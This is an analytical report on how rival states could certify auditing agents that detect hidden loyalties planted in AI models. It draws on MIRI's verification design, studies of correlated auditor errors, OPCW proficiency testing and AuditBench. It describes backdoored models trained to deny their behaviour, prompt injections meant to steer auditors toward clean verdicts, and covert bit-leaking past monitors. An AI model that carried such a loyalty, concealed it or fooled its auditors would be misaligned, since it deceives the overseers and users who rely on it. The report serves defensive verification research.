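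The companies soon feared, as A would, that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working at two companies at once. Neither would help A much, because B's inspector already works for A's rival.

By mid-October six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators start with less access, and those in the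 lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders must therefore take METR's judgement largely on trust. B could more easily trust an inspector it had chosen itself, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. But A would probably show B's inspector less than Anthropic showed METR.

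OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. This resembles the search for a hidden loyalty, but OpenAI presumably wants to know the answer, whereas A's developer might have put the loyalty there. The blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He also notes that nobody forced OpenAI to make them. In early December, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that Amodei had since set out what he thinks AI legislation should include.

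Interviews have also proved delicate. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, citing its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. An engineer in state A who spoke to state B's inspectors might fear prosecution, so a treaty would have to protect such conversations explicitly.

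### What the certificate would cover

A would want to know that a certified inspector will keep its secrets, which vetting and employment rules could address. B would want to know that she can find a hidden loyalty, and showing that requires a proficiency test.

B would learn little from a certificate for the inspector alone, because her results depend on her tools. At 20 conversations a day, she would need almost 14 years to hold 100,000 by hand. If A and B certified only the tool, they would again be relying on the single agreed auditor, with a person present. It therefore makes most sense to certify the two together: named inspectors who use one configuration of the tool, with the access and time that a real inspection would allow. They could take the same blind trial as an AI auditor, and researchers have already run such trials with human teams.

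Such a certificate would lapse whenever the team or the tool changed. If A and B had four teams and updated the tool three times a year, they would need 12 new trials a year even if nobody resigned. Each team would also need new test models every time because its members would remember the old ones, whereas an auditing agent could retake the same test after a memory wipe.

The inspector would also depend on the tool for most of what she sees of A's model, as nuclear inspectors depend on their measuring equipment. If a hidden fault made the tool skip the conversations in which the loyalty appears, she could in good faith sign a report that wrongly clears the model.

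## The case for separate auditors whose findings are compared

B could build its auditor at home, test it on defects B had planted, and never show A the weights. A would need to believe that B's auditor cannot carry secrets out of the building, but not that it works.

Keeping the auditor secret would also make it harder for A to rehearse an attack. A prompt injection is text hidden in the inspected material that steers the auditor toward a clean verdict. If A has a copy of the auditor, it can refine an injection in advance until it works. *Auditor in a Box: Tools for Third-Party Auditing* describes this as a major difficulty of using a public model and suggests two remedies. The signed plan can name several models and let the machine choose one at random, so that an injection has to work on all of them. Or each side can put its own secret injection detector in front of the agreed model. B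 would then need to trust only its own detector, and A would let that detector read the material but output only a few bits.

### The MIRI reference design

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how such cross-checking could work inside a data centre. It is a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Cankaya would give low priority to developing complex chips that two rivals could both trust, a goal that decades of nuclear arms control did not achieve. In his design, both states need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as the splitter, a piece of fused glass with no electronics that copies the light in one fibre into two.

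Suppose A's model has just written control software for B's grid operator. A network tap on the cable at the edge of A's servers picks up the request and the reply. The tap, which cannot interpret the messages, computes a hash of each stretch of traffic, and only the hashes leave the building. A splitter gives A a copy of everything the tap sends, and A recomputes the hashes from its own records to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. A keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch contains. B now holds the hashes, so if A later changed its records, they would no longer match.

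Weeks later, B selects some of the hashes and sends them to A's data centre through a one-way link. A must put the matching traffic into an on-site evaluation room. If any of it is missing or does not match its hash, A fails the challenge.

The room contains at least three small clusters of computers with no outside connection. State A trusts one cluster, State B trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. The clusters use different suppliers, hardware and software, because a weakness shared by all of them would defeat the comparison. Splitters send the same inputs to every cluster.

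Each cluster first repeats the model's computation exactly. This requires fast AI chips, which are too complex for a state to vet fully, so each party uses a small, trusted device to control an untrusted fast machine. B's small device gives the fast machine the inputs but not the reply that A claims the model produced, so a tampered machine can't copy that reply and has to do the computation. The small device then only has to compare the two results. If the weights A declared do not reproduce the software that the grid operator received, A may have served a different model.

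The clusters then check whether the traffic complied with the agreement and compare their verdicts. Nothing leaves the room unless the verdicts match. If the clusters find no problem, the output can be as little as a list of the challenged hashes.

A also has to make sure B's equipment does not hide messages in the outgoing light, for example in its timing or wavelength. A's relay therefore turns the light into an electrical signal and sends it on as new light, in batches or at random moments. B has no reason to trust this relay, so another splitter returns a copy of the relayed signal to B's device, which checks that the content is unchanged.

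This design lets B re-examine old records with better software. To be sure of escaping detection, A would have to hide the loyalty from auditors that do not exist yet.

The design is still a draft, and Cankaya describes its account of possible attacks as under-developed. The evaluation rooms would be especially hard to guard because B's devices would handle A's weights there, and he warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. Some engineering has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects from 2026. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team attacks verification devices and publishes the results, including negative ones.

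### States that do not want to be caught

No system of this kind could stop every violation by a capable state. Cankaya therefore assumes a "covert adversary", a term from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for a party that will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Such a party will not cheat when the probability of detection times the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. If a hidden loyalty is worth 10 to A and A would lose 50 if exposed, any chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter it. By this standard, an auditor that misses 40% of loyalties would still be a strong deterrent.

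The assumption also makes random sampling useful. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, B can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records break the rules, however large the data centre. Sampling works well against large-scale violations, such as a secret training run. It would almost certainly miss a loyalty that affects one reply in ten million, so B would have to use the manifest to pick out records from its grid operator and ministries.

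What A loses if it is exposed depends on whether B can show that A cheated. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A mismatch could come from cheating, a random hardware error or software that misjudged an unusual case. The deterrent weakens if A can blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if B treats every bug as a violation. In the example above, if A could avoid blame half the time, its expected loss from exposure would fall to 25 and B would need a 40% chance of detection. Cankaya wants the states to agree beforehand on stages of disclosure and investigation that end in a finding of error or malice.

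The assumption is also weaker for a loyalty meant to be used in wartime, because A would care much less about exposure once a war had begun. The deterrent therefore has to work before then.

### Inspector agents in the evaluation room

A simple program can check whether a model is on a list of approved models. Deciding whether a new model should go on the list, or whether a reply served a forbidden purpose, takes judgement. The design leaves these judgements to inspection software, including inspector agents, which are AI systems that read the records and give a verdict. It does not prescribe which agents the states should use.

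Cankaya cites early examples. Hausenloy and Li used Anthropic's Claude to build an inspector that reads data on a machine's power use, memory and temperature to judge whether the machine is training or running a model, and how large the model is. In another system, Agentic Witnessing, a language model reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The open problems Cankaya lists include resisting prompt injection and detecting behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model. A hidden loyalty is one such behaviour, so the design offers a place to look for one but does not yet include a method for detecting it.

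Verdicts that rely on judgement are also harder to compare. When three sound clusters repeat a computation exactly, any difference in their results points to a fault or tampering. If all three run the same inspector agent, the comparison still exposes a tampered machine, but the agent's own errors appear three times and look like agreement. If each state brings a different agent, one may catch what another misses, but the agents will also disagree when none has been tampered with.

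### What a second and third opinion add

One variant of the auditor in a box uses five models from five companies in five countries, with a gate that releases only what a majority reports. This is mainly meant to protect A's secrets. A single corrupt model could otherwise signal a secret to B by raising a false alarm, but the gate means at least three of the five would have to collude.

A majority rule does less for B than a rule that counts any single alarm. Suppose three auditors each miss 40% of hidden loyalties and wrongly flag 5% of clean models, and their errors are independent. If any single alarm counts, a hidden loyalty goes undetected only when all three auditors miss it, which happens in 0.4³ = 6.4% of cases. But a clean model passes only if all three clear it, so the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

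If a majority of the three auditors must flag a loyalty to raise an alarm, false alarms fall to 0.7%, because two auditors rarely make the same mistake by chance. However, a loyalty then goes undetected whenever at least two auditors miss it, which happens 35.2% of the time, hardly better than with one auditor. Five auditors under majority rule would still miss 31.7%. If each auditor missed 60% of loyalties, a majority vote of three would miss 64.8%, worse than using one alone.

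All these figures hold only if the auditors err independently. Three identical copies that always err together would miss 40% and falsely flag 5% under either rule, just like a single auditor.

### How independent the auditors would be

Real auditors would fall between these extremes, since many language models share training data and methods, and some share a base model. Researchers have measured how much models' errors overlap, mostly on tests where the models answer questions or judge answers.

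*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A and B therefore could not tell whether two auditors are independent just by knowing which companies made them.

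*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The models it tested also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model only 67%. An auditor that resembles A's model might therefore be lenient toward it even if nobody intended this.

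Auditors from different countries may still make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including American, Chinese and French ones. The models judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula for the effective number of independent judges is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. For these nine models, it gives about 2.2.

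All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may reflect doubtful answer keys. But people would also disagree about whether a model has a loyalty or just an inherited bias.

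The errors of the leading models of 2026 overlapped even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Errors overlapped about as much among leading models from different companies as among three Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones was only 0.07.

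A correlation of 0.56 would remove much of the benefit in the three-auditor example. The table assumes that the auditors act as a single auditor in 56% of cases and independently in the rest, which is the simplest way to produce that correlation.

| Auditors | Rule | Loyalties missed | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 40% | 5% |
| Three, independent errors | Any alarm counts | 6.4% | 14.3% |
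| Three, independent errors | Majority | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| Three, correlation 0.56 | Any alarm counts | 25.2% | 9.1% |
| Three, correlation 0.56 | Majority | 37.9% | 3.1% |
| Three identical copies | Either | 40% | 5% |

The low correlation between large and small models suggests that a third country's auditor could be useful even if it is weaker than A's and B's. However, when Hossain and colleagues put six leading models and five small ones on one panel, the panel's majority was right in 91.5% of the 400 cases, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On another, harder set of questions, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

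None of these experiments involved auditing agents that search for a planted defect. An agent makes many choices during a long investigation, so two agents may differ more in what they miss than two models answering the same question. But the experiments also had no opponent, whereas A would try to hide the loyalty where all the models it can obtain tend to miss it. If B's secret auditor has the same blind spots as public models, A can practice on the public models without access to the auditor.

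The two states could measure how much the auditors' misses overlap by giving all three the same proficiency test. Of 50 disloyal test models, about 3 would get past all three auditors if their errors were independent, and about 13 if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. B might not want to enter its secret auditor in a joint test, but it could run the test on its own, using whatever public models resemble the other two auditors.

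### When the auditors disagree

Three auditors would often disagree. At the error rates above, and if their errors were independent, they would split on 14% of clean models and 72% of disloyal ones. If two models in 100 had a hidden loyalty, about 15 of every 100 inspections would end in a split verdict, and only one or two of those would involve a disloyal model.

In the MIRI design, a split verdict stays in the room and triggers an investigation. Cankaya leaves open what the investigation would involve, since he regards this as partly a political question. B's device could leak one bit by disagreeing on purpose, because B would notice that no verdict had come out. Cankaya therefore proposes a limit on how often splits may happen before they raise suspicion. The limit can be close to zero when the clusters only repeat computations, but with auditors that exercise judgement it would have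 to allow for about 14 honest splits per 100 clean models, and a few deliberate ones would be hard to spot among them.

Voting is a poor way to settle these cases because two of the auditors belong to the parties. A could build an auditor that never raises an alarm. Under majority rule, B's auditor and the third party's would then both have to find the loyalty, and at least one of them would miss it 64% of the time. If one alarm were enough to reject a model, the loyalty would escape both auditors only 16% of the time, but B could block any of A's models by building an auditor that always raises an alarm.

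The states could instead ask the auditor that raised the alarm for its evidence. One auditor may be right when most are wrong, as *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The votes alone didn't show which model to believe. An auditor that has found a loyalty can also hand over the conversation in which the loyalty appeared. The other auditors can repeat that conversation inside the room without revealing anything to either state.

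If this second look confirmed nine in ten true alarms and one in ten false ones, and the auditors were independent, the combined procedure would miss 15.8% of loyalties and wrongly flag 1.4% of clean models, a better balance than either voting rule gives. These confirmation rates are guesses, and A's auditor might reject every alarm regardless of the evidence. The second look should therefore rely on simple programs where possible, for instance to test whether the grid software contains the weakness.

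The second look would not settle whether anyone intended the favouritism. If A's and B's auditors disagreed about that, a third country's auditor could break the tie, but A and B would first have to find a country that can build a capable auditor and that neither suspects of favouring the other. If they couldn't, the case would go to human specialists, or each government would act on its own auditor's finding.

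## How an auditing agent would be tested and certified

B needs to know how often an inspector of A's model, human or AI, would miss a loyalty, and A needs to know how often it would raise a false alarm. The two states can find out by testing the inspector on models that somebody already knows to have or lack a loyalty.

Chemical weapons control has relied on such examinations since the 1990s. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the ban on these weapons, has its samples analysed by outside laboratories, which keep this role only while they pass regular tests. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. Four of the 29 were under suspension in March 2026. States that distrust each other have therefore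 accepted a common examination that can disqualify their own laboratories.

In each test, the organiser adds chemicals to samples, and the laboratories have 15 days to name them. Under the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), a laboratory gains a point for each chemical it identifies and loses one for each it misses. If it reports even one chemical that is not there, it fails the test. In one test described by the OPCW (2025), 24 laboratories earned an A, one earned a B for finding three of the four chemicals, and one earned an F for reporting false positives.

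### From a frozen configuration to a blind trial

A and B would first choose one configuration of the auditing agent, hash every file in it and sign the hashes. The files must include any helper models. In *AuditBench*, a public collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that the most useful tools had a helper model write prompts for the target. A and B need the weights of every model as files, because they cannot certify a fixed configuration if a company hosts the agent or a helper model and can replace it without notice.

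The organiser should start building the test models only after both states have signed. Otherwise, the answers may already be in the agent's training data. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and training data so that others could study auditing, and an agent trained on internet text collected after that may have read what is wrong with each model. If A and B freeze the agent's weights before the test models exist, the agent cannot have read about them in training.

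A would want an auditor that rarely raises an alarm, and B would want one that rarely misses anything, so the test can use both interests. B proposes ways to plant a loyalty that it expects to be hard to find, and A proposes harmless models that might look suspicious, such as one that absorbed A's view of the border from its training data. The organiser trains all the models itself, because if A supplied finished models, it could pass off one with a planted loyalty as clean, and an agent that caught the loyalty would be marked down for a false alarm.

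The organiser also has to check that the planting worked, since a model may go through the training and still behave normally. Even then, the test covers only methods that B and the organiser have thought of, and A has no reason to reveal the best method it knows.

The agent now examines the models in random order, on the same kind of isolated hardware and with the same number of conversations as in a real inspection. After each model, the machine wipes the agent's memory. The agent's instructions must also be the same as in a real inspection, and in particular must not reveal that a model has a defect. OPCW tests once gave laboratories a similar hint. According to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a document from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US, a test set consisted of two containers, with a label showing which was the blank. A laboratory analysing real samples would receive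 three unlabelled containers.

### Three scores

Suppose the trial uses 100 disloyal models and 100 clean ones. The agent flags 80 of the disloyal models, so its detection rate is 80%. It also flags five clean models, so its false-alarm rate is 5%. For 60 of the 80 disloyal models it flags, the agent correctly reports the beneficiary and the circumstances in which the model favours it. Its identification rate, measured across all 100 disloyal models, is therefore 60%.

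In the other 20 cases, the agent correctly concluded that the model had been tampered with, but for the wrong reason. Perhaps the planting had left the model with clumsy phrasing, which the agent took as evidence. A's engineers would probably work more carefully than the organiser, so B should plan on 60% rather than 80%.

The OPCW has a similar concern and requires laboratories to support each identification with at least two analysis techniques and attach all the data. The organiser could likewise require the agent to submit a conversation that shows the loyalty, and would then repeat that conversation. This is possible in the trial because the test models contain no secrets. In a real inspection, the same agent would write the same kind of report, and the agreed program would reduce it to one bit.

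The rules must also limit the number of guesses, and an agent seeking certification should have to commit to one per model. The agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. That works for comparing tools, but an agent that lists ten suspicions for every model would be no use to A and B.

If an agent detects 80 of 100 disloyal models, its true detection rate probably lies between 71% and 87%. Low false-alarm rates take more models to establish. If an agent clears 59 clean models without a mistake, testers can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, it would have to clear 299 without a mistake.

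The OPCW's rule that one false positive fails the test would therefore be too strict for an agent. An agent with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would still fail a trial with 100 clean models 63% of the time. A and B would do better to agree on limits that allow for chance. For instance, the agent might pass if the low end of the range for its detection rate is at least 70% and the high end of the range for its false-alarm rate is at most 12%. Laboratories call this a decision rule. A and B should sign it before they see any results, because afterwards each would argue for the limit that suits it.

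### Why the test needs clean models

An auditor that always answers "loyalty found" would get a perfect score on a test with no clean models, even though it can't tell disloyal models from clean ones.

How strongly an alarm suggests disloyalty depends on how much more often the auditor flags disloyal models than clean ones. In the earlier example, where two models in 100 are disloyal and the auditor catches 80% of them, an alarm raises the probability that a model is disloyal from 2% to about 25% if the false-alarm rate is 5%, but only to about 7.5% if it is 20%. A test without clean models can't measure the false-alarm rate, so B wouldn't know how seriously to take an alarm, and A wouldn't know how often to expect a false one.

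Audits sometimes produce false findings. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tested a method that looks for kinds of questions on which a language model makes unusually many errors. The researchers shuffled the errors at random, so any pattern the method found had to be false. One version, which used 100 meaningless decoy labels for comparison, still found at least one pattern in 22.6% of trials, and in 8.4% a pattern also passed a check on separate data. With 1,000 decoys, these figures fell to 9.8% and 3.7%. An agent that tries thousands of scenarios on A's model will also come across coincidences, and only testing it on clean models can show how often it mistakes them for a loyalty.

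The clean models should also have gone through harmless extra training. Otherwise the agent could do well by flagging every retrained model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested whether agents could tell maliciously retrained models from harmlessly retrained ones, and the harmless ones remained hard to classify. The table gives the detection rates of three versions of the agent at different permitted false-alarm rates.

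| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, training data and an elicited benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same plus summarisation | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same plus summarisation and running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the three versions have nearly equal detection rates. At 1%, adding summarisation cuts detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, and adding the ability to run code raises it to 56.2%. A few clean models that one version scored as very suspicious could cause such swings, which is another reason to use many clean models. A detection rate also means little unless the certificate gives the corresponding false-alarm rate.

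### The agent and the human as examinees

An agent can take far more tests than a person. It could examine each of the 200 models ten times, always from a fresh state, with copies working in parallel. The repeats would also show whether it gives the same verdict each time. A human team that needed two weeks per model would take almost eight years to examine all 200 once, so in practice the team's certificate might be based on tests with ten disloyal models. If the team caught eight of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

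Human inspectors have an advantage because their record still counts when their tools change. A specialist who has found loyalties for five years keeps that experience when she gets new software, even if a strict certificate would require her to retake the test. An agent with a new model, instruction or tool has to be treated as a new candidate, and the table shows how much one extra tool can change its results.

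Retesting a wiped agent on the old test models takes little work as long as its developers know nothing about those models. If the developers learn which models the agent got wrong, they can adjust the next version until it passes on those models without getting any better on others. The organiser should therefore publish only the overall scores and replace any model whose answer has leaked.

The OPCW requires a laboratory to do well in its last three tests. The tests are held twice a year, so this takes about a year, and an agent might be out of date by then. But an agent could take three tests in a week if the organiser had three sets of models ready, so most of the cost would come from building the models.

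### What laboratory standards cover

The OPCW's system uses two standards published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 17043, which reached its final draft as *Conformity assessment* (2023), applies to organisations that run proficiency tests, and ISO/IEC 17025 (2017) applies to laboratories. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the agency runs its tests under 17043 and usually expects laboratories to meet 17025.

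Much of this would work for software. Standard 17043 allows data sets as test items, and model weights are data. It also requires the organiser to be impartial and to keep participants' information confidential. Standard 17025 counts software as equipment, which laboratories must check before use. NATA's *General Accreditation Guidance* (2018), in which Australia's accreditation body summarises the standard, states that laboratories must assess the effect of any change to a validated method and repeat the validation where appropriate. They must also keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work.

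Other provisions are written for human staff. A laboratory must choose, train, supervise and authorise its staff, and they must be able to judge whether a deviation from the procedure matters. Only authorised people may release opinions and interpretations, and someone who did not do the original work must at least review the response to a complaint. An appeal to the same auditor in the sealed machine would not meet that last rule.

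Standard 17043 defines a participant in proficiency testing as a person or an organisation. It notes that the term "proficiency testing" does not usually cover trials of a measuring method, because the organisers of such trials must already know that the laboratories are competent. An auditing agent resembles a method more than a laboratory. A and B might therefore need one approval for the agent and another for the organisation that loads it, seals the machine and starts the inspection, since even the best agent is no help if the operator gives it the wrong file.

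### What the certificate would promise

If the agent passes, A and B sign a certificate. In the running case, it would include the hash of the configuration and the property tested, which is loyalty to a government. It would also state the kinds of target model, languages, type of access and number of conversations the trial covered. Finally, it would give the three scores with their ranges, and an expiry date.

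These limits matter because a method can work on one material and fail on another. ISO/IEC gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water. A laboratory may also validate that procedure for human blood serum. If all the test models had 70 billion parameters and A's model is twenty times as large, the scores may not apply to A's model. Building disloyal test models as large as A's would be expensive, and perhaps only A and a few others could do it.

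A verdict also applies only to the weights the agent received. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, the isolated machine could hold only a compressed copy of the model, with less precise weights. Their design lets the machine attest that the copy came from the original, but the agent would still inspect only the copy. Compression might weaken a rarely triggered loyalty, so B should ask for trials in which the organiser plants the defect in the full model and the agent sees the compressed one.

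### Tools that must be made for each target

An agent that only talks to the target can use the same files at every inspection. An interpretability pipeline's tools often have to be fitted to each target first, because a given number means different things in different models.

One such tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise a property from examples of the target's activations. Another is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often name a feature, for instance "mentions of A's government". Activation readers describe activations in words, but they must also learn how a particular model represents things.

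Sheshadri and colleagues used several tools of this kind. Their main test models were all variants of one public model, Llama 3.3 70B, so a tool fitted to that model could serve for many of them. B could not prepare its tools this way, because A's secret model has no public relative. Only some tools, such as the logit lens, need no training. The logit lens uses the target's own output layer to translate intermediate activations into words, but the researchers still had to pick a layer and a threshold.

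So A and B can certify only the code, examples and settings used to make a pipeline, not the finished pipeline. During each inspection, the sealed machine would use these inputs to produce new weights that neither state has seen. Attestation would show that the machine used the certified inputs, but could not show that the resulting tool works on A's model.

The organiser would therefore have to test the recipe on models that different developers built in different ways, fitting the tools anew to each. A trial on fifty disloyal variants of Llama would mostly measure how well the tools work once fitted to Llama. There may be only a dozen or so suitable families of models, so the margin of error would be wide however many variants the organiser trained. B also has no examples of A's model being disloyal, which it would need to train a probe for disloyalty.

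### Known-answer checks on site

B can find out more by testing the auditor again where the inspection takes place. NATA lists blind samples and retesting retained items among the ways laboratories monitor their results. Similarly, the organiser could mix ten disloyal test models into the inspection without telling the auditor which they are. If the auditor must catch at least six to pass, one that still detects 80% of disloyal models passes 97% of the time, while one that has dropped to 20%, perhaps because of a wrong setting, passes less than 1% of the time.

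Smaller losses are harder to notice. An auditor that has dropped from 80% to 60% would still pass 63% of the time. The check would also miss a fault that affects only A's real model, for instance if someone had altered the auditor to ignore it.

The more useful check for an interpretability pipeline is to plant a known defect in a copy of A's own model. Inside the sealed machine, the agreed program could train the copy to favour an invented company and then test whether the newly fitted tools detect that preference. This might not take much training, since Sheshadri and colleagues planted some behaviours with 6,000 example conversations, half of them ordinary. The planted examples could also help to fit the probe, as long as the program keeps some back for the check.

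If the tools find the invented loyalty, B knows that they work on this model for a loyalty planted in this way. But A's real loyalty might have entered during months of earlier training and look quite different inside the model. If the tools miss the invented loyalty, a clean result from them is weak evidence and the inspection is inconclusive. A could exploit this by building models that are hard to fit the tools to. The agreement should therefore specify what happens after an inconclusive result, for instance that B's ministries may not use the model until another method has cleared it.

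### Expiry, withdrawal and second looks

OPCW laboratories must normally take at least one test every year, even though nerve agents stay the same. AI models change quickly, so an auditor's certificate should probably last months rather than years. It should also lapse early when A releases a new type of model or when researchers publish a new way to hide a defect. B would want short terms, while A might complain that each new trial gives B a chance to demand a more intrusive auditor.

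The OPCW distinguishes suspension from withdrawal. A suspended laboratory stays on the list but receives no real samples. After an error, a laboratory must report the cause and the remedy before it can take the next test (OPCW, 2025). A chemist may trace an error to a contaminated flask, but an agent's developers may be unable to say why it missed a loyalty. They can change the agent and test it again, but passing the new test would not prove that they had removed the cause.

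B has to stop relying on the auditor for the time being. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, signed results let others reject any that came from a software environment later found to be vulnerable. B could reject all verdicts from a withdrawn configuration in the same way.

A flaw found in an auditor also casts doubt on its earlier verdicts. According to NATA, a laboratory that discovers faulty work must consider its effect on previous results and, if necessary, notify customers and recall the work. If an auditor has cleared 93 models and then turns out to overlook a class of loyalties, all 93 need to be checked again, and some may still be running in B's hospitals.

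A later auditor can recheck an earlier audit only if the evidence still exists. The sealed machine is supposed to erase its memory, but it could first save an encrypted copy of the conversations, with the key split between A and B so that neither can read them alone. A new auditor could then reread the conversations inside another sealed machine, but it would find only what the old auditor's questions had revealed. To ask new questions or fit new tools, it would need the weights of the model that was inspected.

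A could store these itself. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. B would hold the hash to check that A later produces the right file. The agreement would have to treat a missing file as a failed inspection, or A could lose the evidence without penalty.

Follow-up audits can also raise false alarms, and the risk accumulates as it does when several auditors inspect side by side. If each auditor has a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, a clean model that goes through four auditors in succession has an 18.5% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The two states should therefore use the stored weights to rerun the conversation that triggered the alarm before either accuses the other.

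## How well auditing agents find planted defects

The examples so far assumed auditors that catch 60% or 80% of hidden loyalties. Researchers have tested real auditing agents on models with planted defects, and most of the scores are lower. The scores depend so heavily on how the researchers planted the defect that A and B could not use any one score as the auditor's detection rate.

### AuditBench

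AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues published in February 2026, is the broadest of these tests. One of its 14 hidden behaviours, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests when users discuss policy, closely resembles the running case. Other models flatter every user, invent citations about AI safety, or praise everything that Anthropic researchers show them while treating everyone else normally.

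Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method. This gave 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and strength of training against confession.

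Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents at first admitted their behaviour in about 51% of answers to test prompts, and those trained on conversations in about 9%. The stronger method of discouraging confession reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most settings it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent examined each target 16 times in each of 13 tool settings, for 896 runs per setting and more than 11,000 in all.

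| Tool added to plain chat | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are simple. In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer and the target has to continue from them. The helper model writes many different prompts for the tool, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

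User sampling worked especially well on the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. When this model had to write a user's message, it often invented a user who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The agent rarely found it through plain chat. If A's engineers had trained the loyalty on conversations with staff of B's grid operator, the same tool might generate users who work there, which would show the auditor where to look.

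### Easy and hard targets

Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the models trained on documents after the milder method, and in 82.6% after the stronger one. The average over all tool settings was 22.2% on the models that had learned from conversations and gone through the stronger method. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

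A state that wanted to hide a loyalty would use whatever method auditors find hardest to detect, so B should plan on the lowest of these figures, not the average. Suppose again that two models in 100 are disloyal and that the auditor wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If the auditor catches 86.6% of loyalties, a clean verdict lowers the probability of a loyalty from 2% to 0.3%. If it catches 22.2%, the probability falls only to 1.6%, so B has learned almost nothing. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, similarly argues that a clean assessment before an AI company releases a model is reassuring only if such assessments reliably detect misaligned models.

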